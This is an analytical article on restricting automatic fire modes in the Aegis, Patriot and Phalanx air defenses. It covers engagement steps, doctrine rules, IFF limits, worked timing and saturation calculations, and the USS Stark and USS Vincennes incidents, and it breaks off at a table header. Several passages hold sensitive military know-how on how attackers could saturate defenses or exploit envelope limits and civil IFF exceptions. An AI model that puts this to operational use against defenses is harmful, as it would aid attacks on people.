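# Restricting automatic fire modes of air and missile defenses during crises

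## How automatic fire modes work and how they can be restricted

Air and missile defenses find and destroy aircraft, drones and missiles before they reach a ship, base or city. Aegis is the radar, computer and missile system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. The US Army and many allied forces operate Patriot, a ground-based system with a radar, a control station and several launchers. Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimeter gun used mostly on ships as a close-in weapon, the last defense against missiles that get past other defenses. All three have an automatic mode, in which the system fires on any target that meets preset conditions unless a person stops it. Designers built this mode for attacks too fast or too large for a person to approve each shot. Because it can also destroy an airliner or friendly aircraft that meets the conditions, officers and researchers have proposed limiting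 it in tense periods and near civil air routes.

In a crisis short of war, most objects on a defender's radar are harmless, such as airliners, neutral aircraft, and patrols with no orders to attack. Shooting one down by mistake kills people the defender did not intend to fight and may start a war.

### One engagement, from detection to assessment

Military writers break an engagement into steps. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain*, a study of naval defense, lists them as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, after which the cycle repeats. When a warship's radar detects an object approaching over the sea, the system opens a track, a continually updated record of the object's position, course, speed and height. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) repeats a US Navy figure that the Aegis radar can follow more than 100 targets while it searches for others and guides missiles. Errors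 can begin at this stage. Montgomery, a US Navy commander, noted that turbulent air and a cluttered coastline can create false tracks or hide real objects.

A person or a computer rule must next give the track an identity, such as friendly, neutral, unknown, suspect or hostile. *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) describes a computer model, built with help from experienced instructors, of the eleven-person air-defense team on an Aegis cruiser. In the research the paper drew on, the most useful cues included the object's radio and radar emissions, course, speed, height, point of origin, and answer to an electronic identification query. A person can add information that the radar cannot supply, for instance from an airline timetable, a radio call to the pilot, or a look from a patrol aircraft.

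A crew that feels more threatened needs less evidence to call a track hostile. Calfee and Rowe modeled this with weighted scores and thresholds based on their experts' advice and on naval practice. In their model, a track that scores 470 counts as neutral at the lowest threat level, suspect at the middle level and hostile at the highest, even though the object has done nothing different. These numbers simplify what people do and should not be read as Navy settings, but the mechanism matters in a crisis because a higher alert level makes crews more likely to label a harmless track hostile.

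The next step is to rank the tracks. The team in the model gives priority to tracks that are new, close or approaching, and to those it has not checked for some time. For a track that appears dangerous, the system calculates a firing solution (the launch time and flight path that would bring a missile to the target) and selects a weapon. On an Aegis ship, the commanding officer decides whether to fire, but may delegate that decision to the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's combat operations on each watch. After launch, a person may still be able to abort the missile in flight. Finally, the radar shows whether the target is gone, and the crew or the system moves on or fires again.

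A person can therefore intervene in this sequence by correcting the identity, by ordering or refusing the shot, or, for a short time after launch, by aborting it. Human authorization means that the system does not fire unless a person explicitly approves the shot. A veto is the power to stop an engagement that will otherwise go ahead. The literature on autonomous weapons often calls the first arrangement a "human in the loop" and the second a "human on the loop".

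### The modes of Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx

The table below follows the comparison of Aegis and Patriot modes in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

| What the mode does | Aegis | Patriot | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves identification to the crew | Manual identification | Manual identification | Weighs position, speed, emissions and the reply to an identification query, then labels the track |
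| Identifies tracks by preset rules | IFF, identification and drop-track doctrines | Automatic identification mode | Sets the rules or the mode beforehand |
| Picks out threats but does not fire | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Orders each engagement |
| Fires on tracks that meet preset conditions | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode | Can halt the engagement |

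In Aegis, the IFF (identification friend or foe) doctrine sends a coded radio query to every track within a chosen area, and friendly aircraft answer automatically. The identification doctrine assigns identity labels to tracks. The drop-track doctrine removes tracks that look like weather or other clutter from an operator's screen. SM is the Standard Missile, the ship's main air-defense missile. The name Auto SM is misleading because in this mode the system only alerts a person, who must then fire. In Auto-Special, the system launches missiles by itself.

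The table is based on a 1987 Army manual, a 1991 Navy training manual and a naval officer's 2003 thesis. It is a good guide to how the designers divided the work between people and machine, but less reliable on the menus and software of a ship or battery today. The current settings are not public.

Identification and engagement have separate settings. A Patriot crew can combine automatic identification with semi-automatic engagement, in which the system identifies and ranks threats but a person must order each shot. That person then decides whether to fire at a track the computer has already labeled hostile. If the label is wrong, human approval prevents a mistaken shot only if the person checks the label against other information. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that check less likely, so a rule requiring human authorization provides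 less protection than it appears to.

According to an engineer at Patriot's main contractor, the company adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Hawley recounts the engineer's explanation in *Patriot Wars* (2017), which draws on his more than 35 years of contact with Patriot as an engineering psychologist. Safeguard was designed to stop the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly fighters and civil traffic share the sky with missiles, and the chance of a wrong identification is much greater. Hawley called the logic "brittle" for this purpose, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

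That changed when the Army upgraded Patriot from 1988 to engage short-range ballistic missiles. Despite his doubts, Hawley accepts that such an engagement is too complex and too quick for a person to direct step by step. He objects to the automatic mode's use against aircraft. He also faults the mode for being nearly all-or-none, because once a crew has switched to automatic, it has few points at which it can influence the engagement short of stopping it. Aegis seems to offer finer control, because the crew writes the conditions under which Auto-Special fires. Calfee and Rowe describe Auto-Special as a rule for one emergency, in which the ship detects a fast anti-ship missile at very close range.

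Phalanx carries out the whole sequence from one mount, which has its own radar and fire control. In its automatic air-defense setting, it searches, tracks, evaluates and fires without further orders. In its manual setting, it tracks the target and signals that it recommends firing, and an operator presses the button. Phalanx sends no IFF query and selects targets by their motion, chiefly their speed and whether they are closing on the ship. The crew therefore has to keep friendly aircraft out of its way or keep the gun out of automatic mode while they are near. Calfee and Rowe's model gave Phalanx a range of one nautical mile and an even chance of hitting. A missile at 600 knots covers that mile in six seconds, which leaves an operator very little time to press the button. The short range also favors automatic fire because an airliner on its normal route seldom comes within a mile of a warship.

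### Doctrine statements

A doctrine statement is an if-then rule that an Aegis crew enters in advance to tell the system how to treat tracks that match it. According to Montgomery, a rule can use a track's range, bearing, height, course and speed; how close it will pass to the ship; its identity and IFF reply; and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. Before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of the weapons it is likely to meet and writes rules to suit them. It should revise the rules when the ship moves to another region.

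A hypothetical rule might be to fire missiles at any air track that is within 15 nautical miles, is flying below 500 feet and faster than 400 knots, will pass within one mile of the ship, and gives no friendly IFF reply.

An anti-ship missile at 50 feet and 600 knots meets every condition. An airliner cruising at 35,000 feet on a route that crosses above the ship meets every condition except the 500-foot altitude limit. It is within range, it flies faster than 400 knots, its path over the ground passes within a mile of the ship, and it gives no friendly reply. If the crew deletes the altitude limit because it worries about missiles that dive from high altitude, the rule becomes better at stopping missiles, but the next airliner on that route qualifies as a target. Even with the limit, the rule would target a friendly fighter returning low and fast with a broken transponder, the radio that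 sends the friendly reply.

The crew could write an exception for tracks that answer on a civil code, or for tracks inside a published air route. An attacker could then send a civil code or fly down the route. Exceptions also add rules, and Montgomery interviewed operators and found that they already distrusted automatic operation, partly because they did not fully understand how the rules interact. A crew that adds rules to protect airliners may well be less able to predict what its system will do.

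### What IFF can and cannot establish

An IFF set sends out a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode 3, in which an air traffic controller gives the pilot a four-digit code and the transponder returns it to any set that queries it. Mode 2 is a military mode. Mode 4 and its successor, Mode 5, are encrypted, and an aircraft can reply correctly only if its equipment holds the current key.

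Armed forces do not give the keys for encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) to airlines, because an enemy would soon obtain a key that every airline held, and the key would then be useless for identification. Airliners therefore never answer encrypted military queries. Neither do enemy bombers, neutral military transport planes, or friendly aircraft whose transponders have failed or whose crews have loaded the wrong key. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but IFF cannot identify an enemy, because the lack of a reply is only very weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

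A civil transponder reply helps identify an aircraft but doesn't prove that it is civilian, because a military aircraft can carry a civil transponder and send any code its pilot selects. Operators can also attach a reply to the wrong track. Montgomery recounts that in 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes attributed a military Mode 2 reply to an Iranian airliner that was answering on Mode 3.

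Crews have long known that the equipment fails. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual whose author warned that the IFF set might be working badly and advised sending as many aircraft as possible to look at a silent contact. If time was short, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". That advice suits a war at sea with few airliners nearby. Near a civil air route in a crisis, the assumption would usually be wrong, because nearly every silent contact there will be an airliner or some other aircraft that never had the key.

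### The restrictions

Commanders can restrict automatic fire in at least seven ways. Some keep the system from firing until a person acts, and others limit what it can fire at automatically. None of the seven changes how the system identifies tracks.

The most familiar demand is that a person authorize each shot. On Patriot this means the semi-automatic mode, and on Aegis it means Auto SM or manual operation. The system can still detect, identify and rank targets and prepare a firing solution, but it cannot launch until someone orders it to. An operator at the console may need only seconds to give that order, whereas a headquarters elsewhere also needs a working radio link. Hawley describes the extreme form, which the US Air Force imposed during the 2003 Iraq war. It took engagement authority away from Patriot units, even in self-defense, so that they could fire only on specific orders from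 outside. He judged that this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive before such an order could. Montgomery similarly argues that on ships, relying on human approval as a safeguard grows more dangerous as rival navies acquire supersonic missiles.

Automatic fire with a veto restricts the system least. The system can still engage everything that meets the conditions at full speed, while a person watches and can halt an engagement or abort a missile. The veto protects against an error only if that person notices it in time. Hawley came to think it unreasonable to expect people to supervise reliably in this way, since they are poor at staying vigilant for hours and at keeping track of enough of the situation to know when to step in. If he is right, a veto will stop few mistakes.

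Commanders can instead narrow the engagement envelope, the limits of speed, height, direction, distance and area within which a system may fire automatically. A ship might allow automatic fire only below 500 feet, or only toward a hostile coast. The system still reacts at full speed inside the envelope, but a person must order any shot outside it. The restriction works well where threats and harmless traffic fly differently, as sea-skimming missiles and airliners do. It works badly against an attacker who knows or guesses the limits, and it helps little with slow drones, which may fly as slowly as light aircraft.

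A version of the same idea sorts by type of target, allowing automatic fire at missiles but not at aircraft. The system could still engage ballistic missiles at once, but an operator would have to approve any shot at an aircraft. This follows from Hawley's argument that people have time to deal with aircraft but often have none for ballistic missiles. Patriot can already make something like this distinction, since Hawley writes of batteries in a "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode" in 2003. The restriction does not protect an aircraft that the system mistakes for a missile, as Patriot did in Iraq.

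Weapons control status is a standing order that sets how sure a crew must be before it fires. Under "weapons free" a crew may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. "Weapons tight" allows fire only at targets positively identified as hostile. "Weapons hold" forbids fire except in self-defense or on a formal order. The step from free to tight matters for airliners because they cannot prove that they are friendly in the military sense, and tight does not require them to. However, the status is an order to people, so it restricts an automatic mode only to the extent that the crew's settings implement it. The protection tight gives also depends on the rules for declaring a track hostile. Hold still allows self-defense, which a crew will invoke whenever the system reports a missile coming at it.

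Commanders can prevent automatic firing by disabling the launchers instead of changing the computer's mode. Patriot crews can put their launchers on standby, in which case the system stays in automatic mode and continues to track and select targets but cannot fire. Commanders did this in Iraq in 2003, which Hawley interprets as an attempt to get a second look before any engagement. Aegis ships have a similar control, the Fire Inhibit Switch, which works with a key and disables the vertical missile launchers. According to Montgomery, it is part of a deliberate human break before firing, which Navy crews normally keep in peacetime. If a Patriot launcher returns from standby to ready while the system is still in automatic mode, it may fire immediately at a track that already qualifies, even if the officer only meant to prepare the launchers.

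The simplest restriction is to switch the automatic mode off. Patriot crews then use semi-automatic engagement, and Aegis crews deactivate Auto-Special. Both systems still find and rank threats, so the result is close to requiring authorization for each shot. Switching to manual weakens Phalanx more, because a person must then act within the last few seconds of a missile's flight. The main difference from requiring approval is how the restriction is reversed. A captain who has only ordered crews to ask first can cancel that order verbally, but if the mode is off, someone must remember that it is off, decide that the crisis has become an attack, and turn it on again before the missile arrives.

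## What human authorization costs in time

The missile keeps approaching while a person decides whether to approve a shot. The effect of the delay depends on how far away the defender first sees the missile, how fast it flies, and how many shots fit into the time left. The worked example below uses round, illustrative numbers that do not describe any real ship or missile.

### One missile

Take a ship with its radar 15 meters above the water and an anti-ship missile flying at 5 meters. The curve of the earth hides the missile until it crosses the radar horizon, which is why some missiles skim the surface. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) lists this shorter line of sight among the advantages of flying low. In kilometers, with heights in meters, the horizon is about

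4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height) = 4.12 × (3.87 + 2.24) ≈ 25 km.

The constant allows for the atmosphere, which bends the radar beam slightly around the earth.

Suppose also that the ship needs 10 seconds to form a track, that its interceptors fly at 900 meters per second, and that it cannot intercept anything closer than 2.5 km. It fires one interceptor, takes 3 seconds to see whether the target is destroyed, and then decides whether to fire again. Atkinson and Kress, in *Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, call this tactic shoot-look-shoot. Each decision to fire takes 2 seconds in automatic mode and 15 seconds when a human must authorize every shot.

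A missile flying at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the 25 km in 83 seconds. It flies 3 km while the ship forms the track and another 0.6 km during the 2-second automatic decision, so the first interceptor launches when the missile is 21.4 km away. The two close at 1,200 meters per second, and the interceptor covers three quarters of the gap, so they meet 16.1 km from the ship. If the shot misses, the missile flies another 1.5 km during the 3-second check and the next decision, and the second interceptor launches when the missile is 14.6 km away. With human authorization, the missile flies 4.5 km during each decision instead of 0.6 km.

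| Shot | Automatic: missile's distance at launch | Automatic: distance at intercept | Human: missile's distance at launch | Human: distance at intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4 km | 16.1 km | 17.5 km | 13.1 km |
| 2 | 14.6 km | 10.9 km | 7.7 km | 5.8 km |
| 3 | 9.4 km | 7.1 km | 0.4 km | too close |
| 4 | 5.6 km | 4.2 km | | |
| 5 | 2.7 km | too close | | |

Requiring human authorization leaves time for two shots instead of the four possible in automatic mode. If each shot independently has a 0.7 chance of destroying the missile, the missile survives four shots with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent, and two shots with probability 0.3², or 9 percent. Waiting for authorization makes a hit on the ship about eleven times as likely.

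Delay reduces the number of shots in steps, because only whole shots count. In this example, a decision within 4.7 seconds still leaves time for four shots, one within 10.8 seconds leaves time for three, and one within 23.4 seconds leaves time for two. Training that cut the decision time from 15 seconds to 12 would add no shots here, while cutting it to 10 would add one.

A missile at 850 meters per second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, reaches the ship 29 seconds after it crosses the horizon. It flies 8.5 km while the ship tracks it and 1.7 km during the automatic decision, so the interceptor launches when the missile is 14.8 km away and meets it 7.6 km from the ship. If that shot misses, a second interceptor would meet the missile at 1.7 km, which is closer than the minimum distance for an interception. The automatic mode therefore gets one shot, and the missile gets through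 30 percent of the time. A person who takes 15 seconds to decide gives the order when the missile is 3.8 km away, too late for any shot, while a person who takes 13 seconds still has time for one.

### Published engagement times

The timings in the example above are invented, but published figures suggest they are about the right size. Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* works through a similar case with 10 seconds between detection and launch, compared with 12 seconds for tracking and automatic decision in the example. The radar detects the missile at 56 km, and the interceptor flies at the speed of sound. It meets an equally fast missile 26 km out, but a missile flying at three times the speed of sound only 11 km out. Adding a 15-second approval would reduce the second distance to about 7.5 km.

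*Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a training text on the automated defenses of non-Aegis ships, gives the time between detection and engagement as less than a minute. In the example, the first intercept of the slower missile comes after about 30 seconds in automatic mode and 40 with human authorization. The missile speed is similar to that in a real attack. In 1987 an Iraqi pilot fired an Exocet at the frigate USS Stark from 22.5 nautical miles. The blog Station HYPO gives the flight time as about two minutes, which implies a speed of roughly 350 meters per second.

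The 15 seconds for a person is harder to check. The best public figure comes from Commander Jeremy Robertson, captain of the destroyer USS Carney, whose crew faced anti-ship ballistic missiles in the Red Sea. *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) quotes him as saying that the process took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. In that time the crew had to establish that the missile was inbound, check that it was within reach, and make sure that nobody was on deck. If those figures are decision times, a nine-second crew in the example would get three shots at the slower missile and one at the faster, while a 20-second crew would get two shots at the slower missile and none at the faster. Robertson may have included detection time, in which case his crew decided faster.

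His sailors were also in a place where they expected an attack, and they were looking at ballistic missiles, which resemble nothing else in the sky. A crew facing an unidentified aircraft near a civil air route has more to find out. One radio call to the pilot and the wait for a reply could take the whole 15 seconds. That is probably too short for the cases that most worry people who want human authorization.

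### Several missiles at once

An attacker who can fire one missile can often fire four. Naval analysts model such an exchange as a subtraction. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991), the defender's actions are subtracted from the attacker's pulse of missiles, and damage is proportional to the remainder divided by the target's staying power, which is the number of hits a ship can take before it is out of action. *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (Hughes, 1995) used a simple model of this kind to compare warships.

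A saturation attack is one in which more weapons arrive together than the defense can engage one after another. In the example the slower missiles saturate an automatic ship when five arrive together, because it has only four shots to spread among them. Three are enough to saturate a ship that needs human authorization for every shot. For the faster missiles the numbers are two and one. The chance that at least one 300-meter-per-second missile gets through follows from the same 0.7 per shot:

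| Missiles arriving together | Automatic, four shots | Human authorization, two shots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 9% |
| 2 | 8% | 51% |
| 3 | 35% | 100% |
| 4 | 76% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Against four missiles, the automatic ship stops 2.8 on average and takes 1.2 hits, while the ship that waits for human authorization stops 1.4 and takes 2.6. If two hits put a ship out of action, the automatic ship is more likely than not to remain in action. The other ship never does, because at least two missiles always hit it.

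So far the ship has waited for each result before it fires again. Real ships can have several interceptors in the air at once, which makes the human delay matter more because approvals form a queue. Suppose eight of the slower missiles cross the horizon together, the ship can guide any number of interceptors, and one person approves shots one at a time. The first approval comes 25 seconds after detection, with the missiles 17.5 km away. The second comes at 40 seconds and 13 km, the third at 55 seconds and 8.5 km, and the fourth at 70 seconds and 4 km. The missiles arrive at 83 seconds, two seconds before the fifth approval would come, so four of the eight reach the ship without being fired at. In automatic mode the eighth interceptor leaves 26 seconds after detection, with the missiles still 17 km out and time for a second round.

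Because approvals queue, the shape of a raid also matters. In a stream raid, missiles follow the same path with gaps between them. If they come 5 seconds apart and each approval takes 15 seconds, the approver falls 10 seconds further behind with every missile. If the gaps were 15 seconds or more, no queue would form. Boord and Hoffman rate an azimuth raid, in which missiles arrive at the same moment from different directions, as the worst case for a defender's timeline.

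### Restrictions that cost no seconds

Much of this delay comes from making a person approve each shot separately, judging one track and ordering fire at it. The queue of shots awaiting approval disappears if the person instead approves fire against the whole raid. To do that, the person judges that an attack is under way and lets the system engage every track that meets stated conditions, within a stated area and for a stated time.

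In the example, a ship that needs one 15-second approval and then operates automatically can fire four times at a single slower missile, as many as the fully automatic ship. Against the eight missiles, it launches its last interceptor at 39 seconds, when the missiles are 13 km away. The approval still takes 15 seconds, so it comes too late if it begins when the faster missile appears. Approval given before any missile crosses the horizon, based on a launch report or a warning from another ship, causes no delay.

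The drawback of raid approval is that nobody has looked at each track. It protects against a system that starts firing when no attack is happening, but gives little protection to an airliner or a returning fighter that meets the approval's conditions during one. Its value depends heavily on how narrowly the commander sets those conditions and how soon the approval expires.

A veto also adds no delay, because the person thinks while the interceptor flies. In the slower case, nearly 20 seconds pass between the completed track and the first intercept, 2 for the automatic decision and almost 18 for the interceptor's flight. Someone who needs 15 seconds to recognize a mistake has about 5 to spare, if the crew can abort the interceptor in flight. Against the faster missile, the whole interval is only about 10 seconds, so the same person would recognize the mistake too late to prevent the intercept.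 Hawley's doubt that people can supervise this way for hours applies to both cases.

An engagement envelope that the crew sets beforehand does not delay firing if it limits height, speed or direction, but a limit on distance can. If the ship in the example may fire automatically only within 10 km, it cannot launch its first interceptor until the slower missile has flown 15 km past the horizon. The ship then gets two shots, the same number as when a human authorizes each one. The 15-nautical-mile limit in the sample doctrine statement above would cause no delay here, because the missile first appears inside that distance.

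These figures count only the losses from missiles that get through, and leave out people killed when a defense fires by mistake. The Stark lost 37 sailors without firing a shot, but a year later the Vincennes fired two missiles at an airliner and killed 290 people.

### What the example leaves out

So far, this section has accounted for overlapping shots only through the queue. Aegis shares the time of its illumination radars, which light up a target so that an interceptor can home on it, among many targets at once. Without this sharing, a ship could engage only as many targets at once as it has such radars, according to the trade magazine Electronics For You. The number it can actually engage is secret. Boord and Hoffman write that launchers usually release missiles one at a time, so even a ship that fires automatically has a queue, though a much faster one.

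A second ship brings more interceptors and another person to approve firing them, but it may fire at the same missile as the first. Ousborne, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, warned that one ship has limited opportunities to defend another against sea-skimming missiles, and that ships near coasts often operate alone.

Early warning could change the result more than anything else on the list. By the same horizon formula, a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 meters detects the missile from about 235 km, or 13 minutes before it arrives at 300 meters per second. The ship may still have to wait for its own radar to detect the missile before it can guide an interceptor, but the person can decide in the meantime. Human authorization for each shot then adds little delay, at least against a small raid. A ship cannot get much of this benefit by itself because it can carry a radar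 only so high.

Jamming reduces warning time by delaying detection, and it also hides the missile's range and bearing. Each kilometer of lost warning takes away 3.3 seconds against the slower missile. Boord and Hoffman describe jammers that record a radar pulse and send it back late, which creates false missiles behind the real one. An automatic system may waste interceptors on these and on decoys. A person might recognize some of them, but each one also lengthens the queue for approval.

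Finally, the example assumes that the ship never runs out of interceptors. A crew that must wait for approval can recover some safety by firing in pairs. Two pairs fired at the slower missile leave the same 0.8 percent chance that it hits the ship as four single shots, if the shots in a pair fail independently. But the ship then uses 2.2 interceptors per missile on average instead of 1.4. Stocks are limited, so firing in pairs to make up for a slower decision uses them up faster. By early 2024 the US Navy had fired about 100 Standard Missiles in the Red Sea, at up to $4 million each, according to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*. Firing in pairs does not help against the 850-meter-per-second missile, because approval comes too late for even one shot.

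### Ballistic missiles

A ballistic missile climbs far above the horizon, so a defender with the right radars and satellites can see it for minutes. Ignoring air resistance, a missile fired 300 km along the most efficient path is in flight for about four minutes, and one fired 1,000 km for seven and a half. A ship or battery can reach the missile only near the end of its path, so much of that time can't be used for shooting. The 300-km missile comes down at about 1,700 meters per second, so it covers 25 km during a 15-second approval.

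The time crews have to respond varies widely. The Carney's crew had 9 to 20 seconds, while Patriot crews at Al Udeid air base in Qatar had about two minutes in 2025. Two minutes is enough for someone at the console to approve a first shot, and perhaps shots against a whole raid, but it is probably too little for a distant headquarters to do so. If warning comes early enough, the person can approve the engagement while the missile is still out of range, so the approval does not delay the shot.

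The judgment is also simpler than it is for an aircraft, because no airliner flies at 1,700 meters per second. The speed difference helps only if the system has classified the track correctly, which Patriot did not always do in Iraq.

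## USS Stark and USS Vincennes, 1987 and 1988

During the Iran-Iraq War, both countries attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, and the US Navy kept warships there to protect shipping. The crews of two of those warships made opposite mistakes within fourteen months. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi pilot hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the crew never fired a shot. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard.

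### The attack on Stark

The U.S. Navy (2018) has released a censored copy of the formal investigation that Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led in 1987. Staff of the House Armed Services Committee held a separate inquiry. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, an article from May 1988, describes the Navy's version as more authoritative because Sharp's team cross-examined everyone involved, while the congressional staff interviewed only enlisted sailors.

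At 8 p.m., more than an hour before the missiles hit, an American radar plane warned Stark that an Iraqi Mirage F1 fighter was approaching. At 8:15 the captain told the tactical action officer to watch it closely, because recent Iraqi flights had been going further south. He then went to the bridge and, shortly before 9, to his cabin. At 8:50 the sailor who operated both Phalanx and one of the fire control radars left for the toilet without telling either of the officers in charge of the combat information center, the room from which a crew runs its sensors and weapons. He was still away when the missiles hit.

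The ship's own radar first picked up the jet at 8:58. At 9:02 a petty officer calculated that it would pass within four nautical miles. A minute later, with the jet 43 miles away, he asked permission to send the standard radio warning, and the tactical action officer answered, "No, wait." The officers on watch expected the jet to fly past harmlessly and were getting ready to collect data for a routine report.

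At 9:05 the pilot turned toward Stark from 32.5 miles away, and at first nobody noticed. He launched his first missile at about 9:07, around the time that the tactical action officer saw the new course on radar, sent for the captain and ordered warnings. An ensign went to take over the weapons console but had to ask the executive officer, the ship's second in command, who had come in to discuss administrative matters, to get up from it. The pilot launched his second missile at 9:08. A lookout saw the first missile coming and reported it by telephone, but the message did not reach the tactical action officer. Both missiles hit at 9:09, 20 to 30 seconds apart.

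### Phalanx on standby

Phalanx was on standby throughout. Sharp found that neither the tactical action officer nor the senior technician on watch had even switched it to its manual air-defense setting. Other accounts differ, including The National Interest's *USS Stark*, which says the ship's sensors and close-in weapon all failed to detect the missiles. That would mean the gun was searching and missed them. Sharp's finding is much better evidence because his team began questioning the crew within days. The magazine also says a business jet fired the missiles, while Sharp's team identified the aircraft as a fighter.

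Nothing in the public text shows that a commander had ordered the gun out of automatic mode to protect aircraft. The Navy blacked out several passages on the ship's weapons, so such an order remains possible. The simpler explanation is that the crew did not expect an attack and had not prepared for one. The captain believed the ship was at condition yellow, while the tactical action officer believed it was at condition white, a lower state of alert.

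Automatic mode alone would probably not have saved the ship. Phalanx sits at the stern on frigates of this class, and the missiles came from 30 degrees off the port bow. From first detection to impact, Stark never turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire. The gun also had a badly connected wire in its elevation control circuit and had repeatedly failed a test. The captain knew of the fault, but his combat systems officer had told him the gun would still work in an emergency setting.

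Calfee and Rowe gave Phalanx an even chance of hitting a missile in their model. At those odds, if the wire had been sound, the ship had turned and the gun had been in automatic mode, the ship would have stopped both missiles a quarter of the time and at least one three quarters of the time. A single missile could still have killed many sailors. The first missile did not explode, yet Sharp judged it more damaging than the second because it carried burning propellant further into the ship.

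Setting the Phalanx to automatic would have added very little risk that evening. The gun reaches about a mile, and the Iraqi jet was still about ten miles away when the first missile hit. Any aircraft on a normal civil route would also have been far out of range.

The need for human authorization didn't cause the delay either. Eleven minutes passed between first detection and impact, and about two between the pilot's turn and his first launch. That was ample time for a 15-second approval, but nobody asked for one. The crew locked a fire control radar on the jet only at 9:09, when the first missile was about to hit.

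A second ship, the Israeli corvette INS Hanit, lost four sailors off Beirut on 14 July 2006, when Hezbollah hit it with an anti-ship missile. It carried the Phalanx gun system and Barak interceptor missiles, but Israeli press accounts reported that the crew had not activated its missile defenses. Most attributed this to an intelligence failure, since the crew did not know that Hezbollah had such a weapon. Some early accounts instead reported that the defenses were off because Israeli aircraft were flying nearby and an automatic defense might have hit them. If that were true, Hanit would be a direct example of lives lost to a restriction on automatic fire. The intelligence explanation seems better supported, which would make the case resemble Stark's, but the full inquiry is not public.

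### The rules of engagement before and after

The rules in force in May 1987 gave a commander both the right and the responsibility to take all possible measures to protect his ship, and they included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." A crew was to ask an unidentified aircraft for its identity and intentions, warn it if it kept closing, and take more forceful action if it ignored the warning. Stark's crew sent its first radio call at 9:08, when a missile was already in the air, and did not use the prescribed words.

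Briefers had told the Stark's officers that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The crew seems to have taken in only the first point. Sharp concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship before the first hit if the crew had used it properly, in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

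The Navy then changed the rules, but it has published little of either version. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later wrote that the revision clarified commanders' authority to act when an aircraft or boat showed hostile intent. Superiors stressed that commanders did not have to be shot at before responding. The old rules had already allowed a ship to fire first in self-defense, so the revision probably changed the emphasis more than the authority commanders had.

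Captains arriving in the Gulf in 1988 also knew what had happened to Stark's captain after he waited too long. The Navy reprimanded him and his weapons officer, and both left the service, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

In September 1987 the United States also reissued a notice telling pilots over the Gulf to listen on the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves. Under the notice, aircraft that failed to answer or flew in a threatening way might be at risk. The notice moved part of the burden of avoiding a mistake from the ship to the pilot, and it protected only pilots who were listening.

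### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Rear Admiral William Fogarty investigated the loss of Flight 655. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and the comments of the senior officers who reviewed them. The ship's magnetic tapes were an unusually good source for his team. They recorded the position, speed, height and IFF replies of every track Aegis followed, and nearly every button its operators pressed.

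The crew of Vincennes was expecting trouble. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence officers had warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend. On the morning of 3 July Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter. At 10:13 local time Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on the boats.

Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. The radar detected it at once, 47 nautical miles away. Following the ship's procedure, an operator labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but the departure did not match a scheduled time. Vincennes began radio warnings at 10:19.

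At about 10:20 the supervisor announced that the aircraft was giving a military Mode 2 reply, code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. His console queried a fixed area that did not follow the track he had selected. He had left the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds after takeoff, so the console was still querying the sky around Bandar Abbas as the aircraft flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio waves unusually far, and a military aircraft on the ground there probably sent the Mode 2 reply. Aegis recorded only a civil code from Flight 655, Mode 3, 6760.

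Someone then attached the label "F-14" to the track on the ship's large display. At 10:21 an officer stood up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the track was possibly a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard. At about the same time, the ship's senior air-defense officer told the regional commander by radio that Vincennes intended to shoot down an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away.

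When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers held his fire because his crew had detected none of the radar signals he expected from a fighter. He was also fighting the gunboats with one of his two guns jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell to the floor. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began calling out that it was descending, growing louder as it came closer. The senior air-defense officer passed this on without looking at the console in front of him. At 10:24 Rogers ordered two Standard Missiles fired, and they hit the Airbus eight miles from the ship.

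| | What the crew reported | What Aegis recorded |
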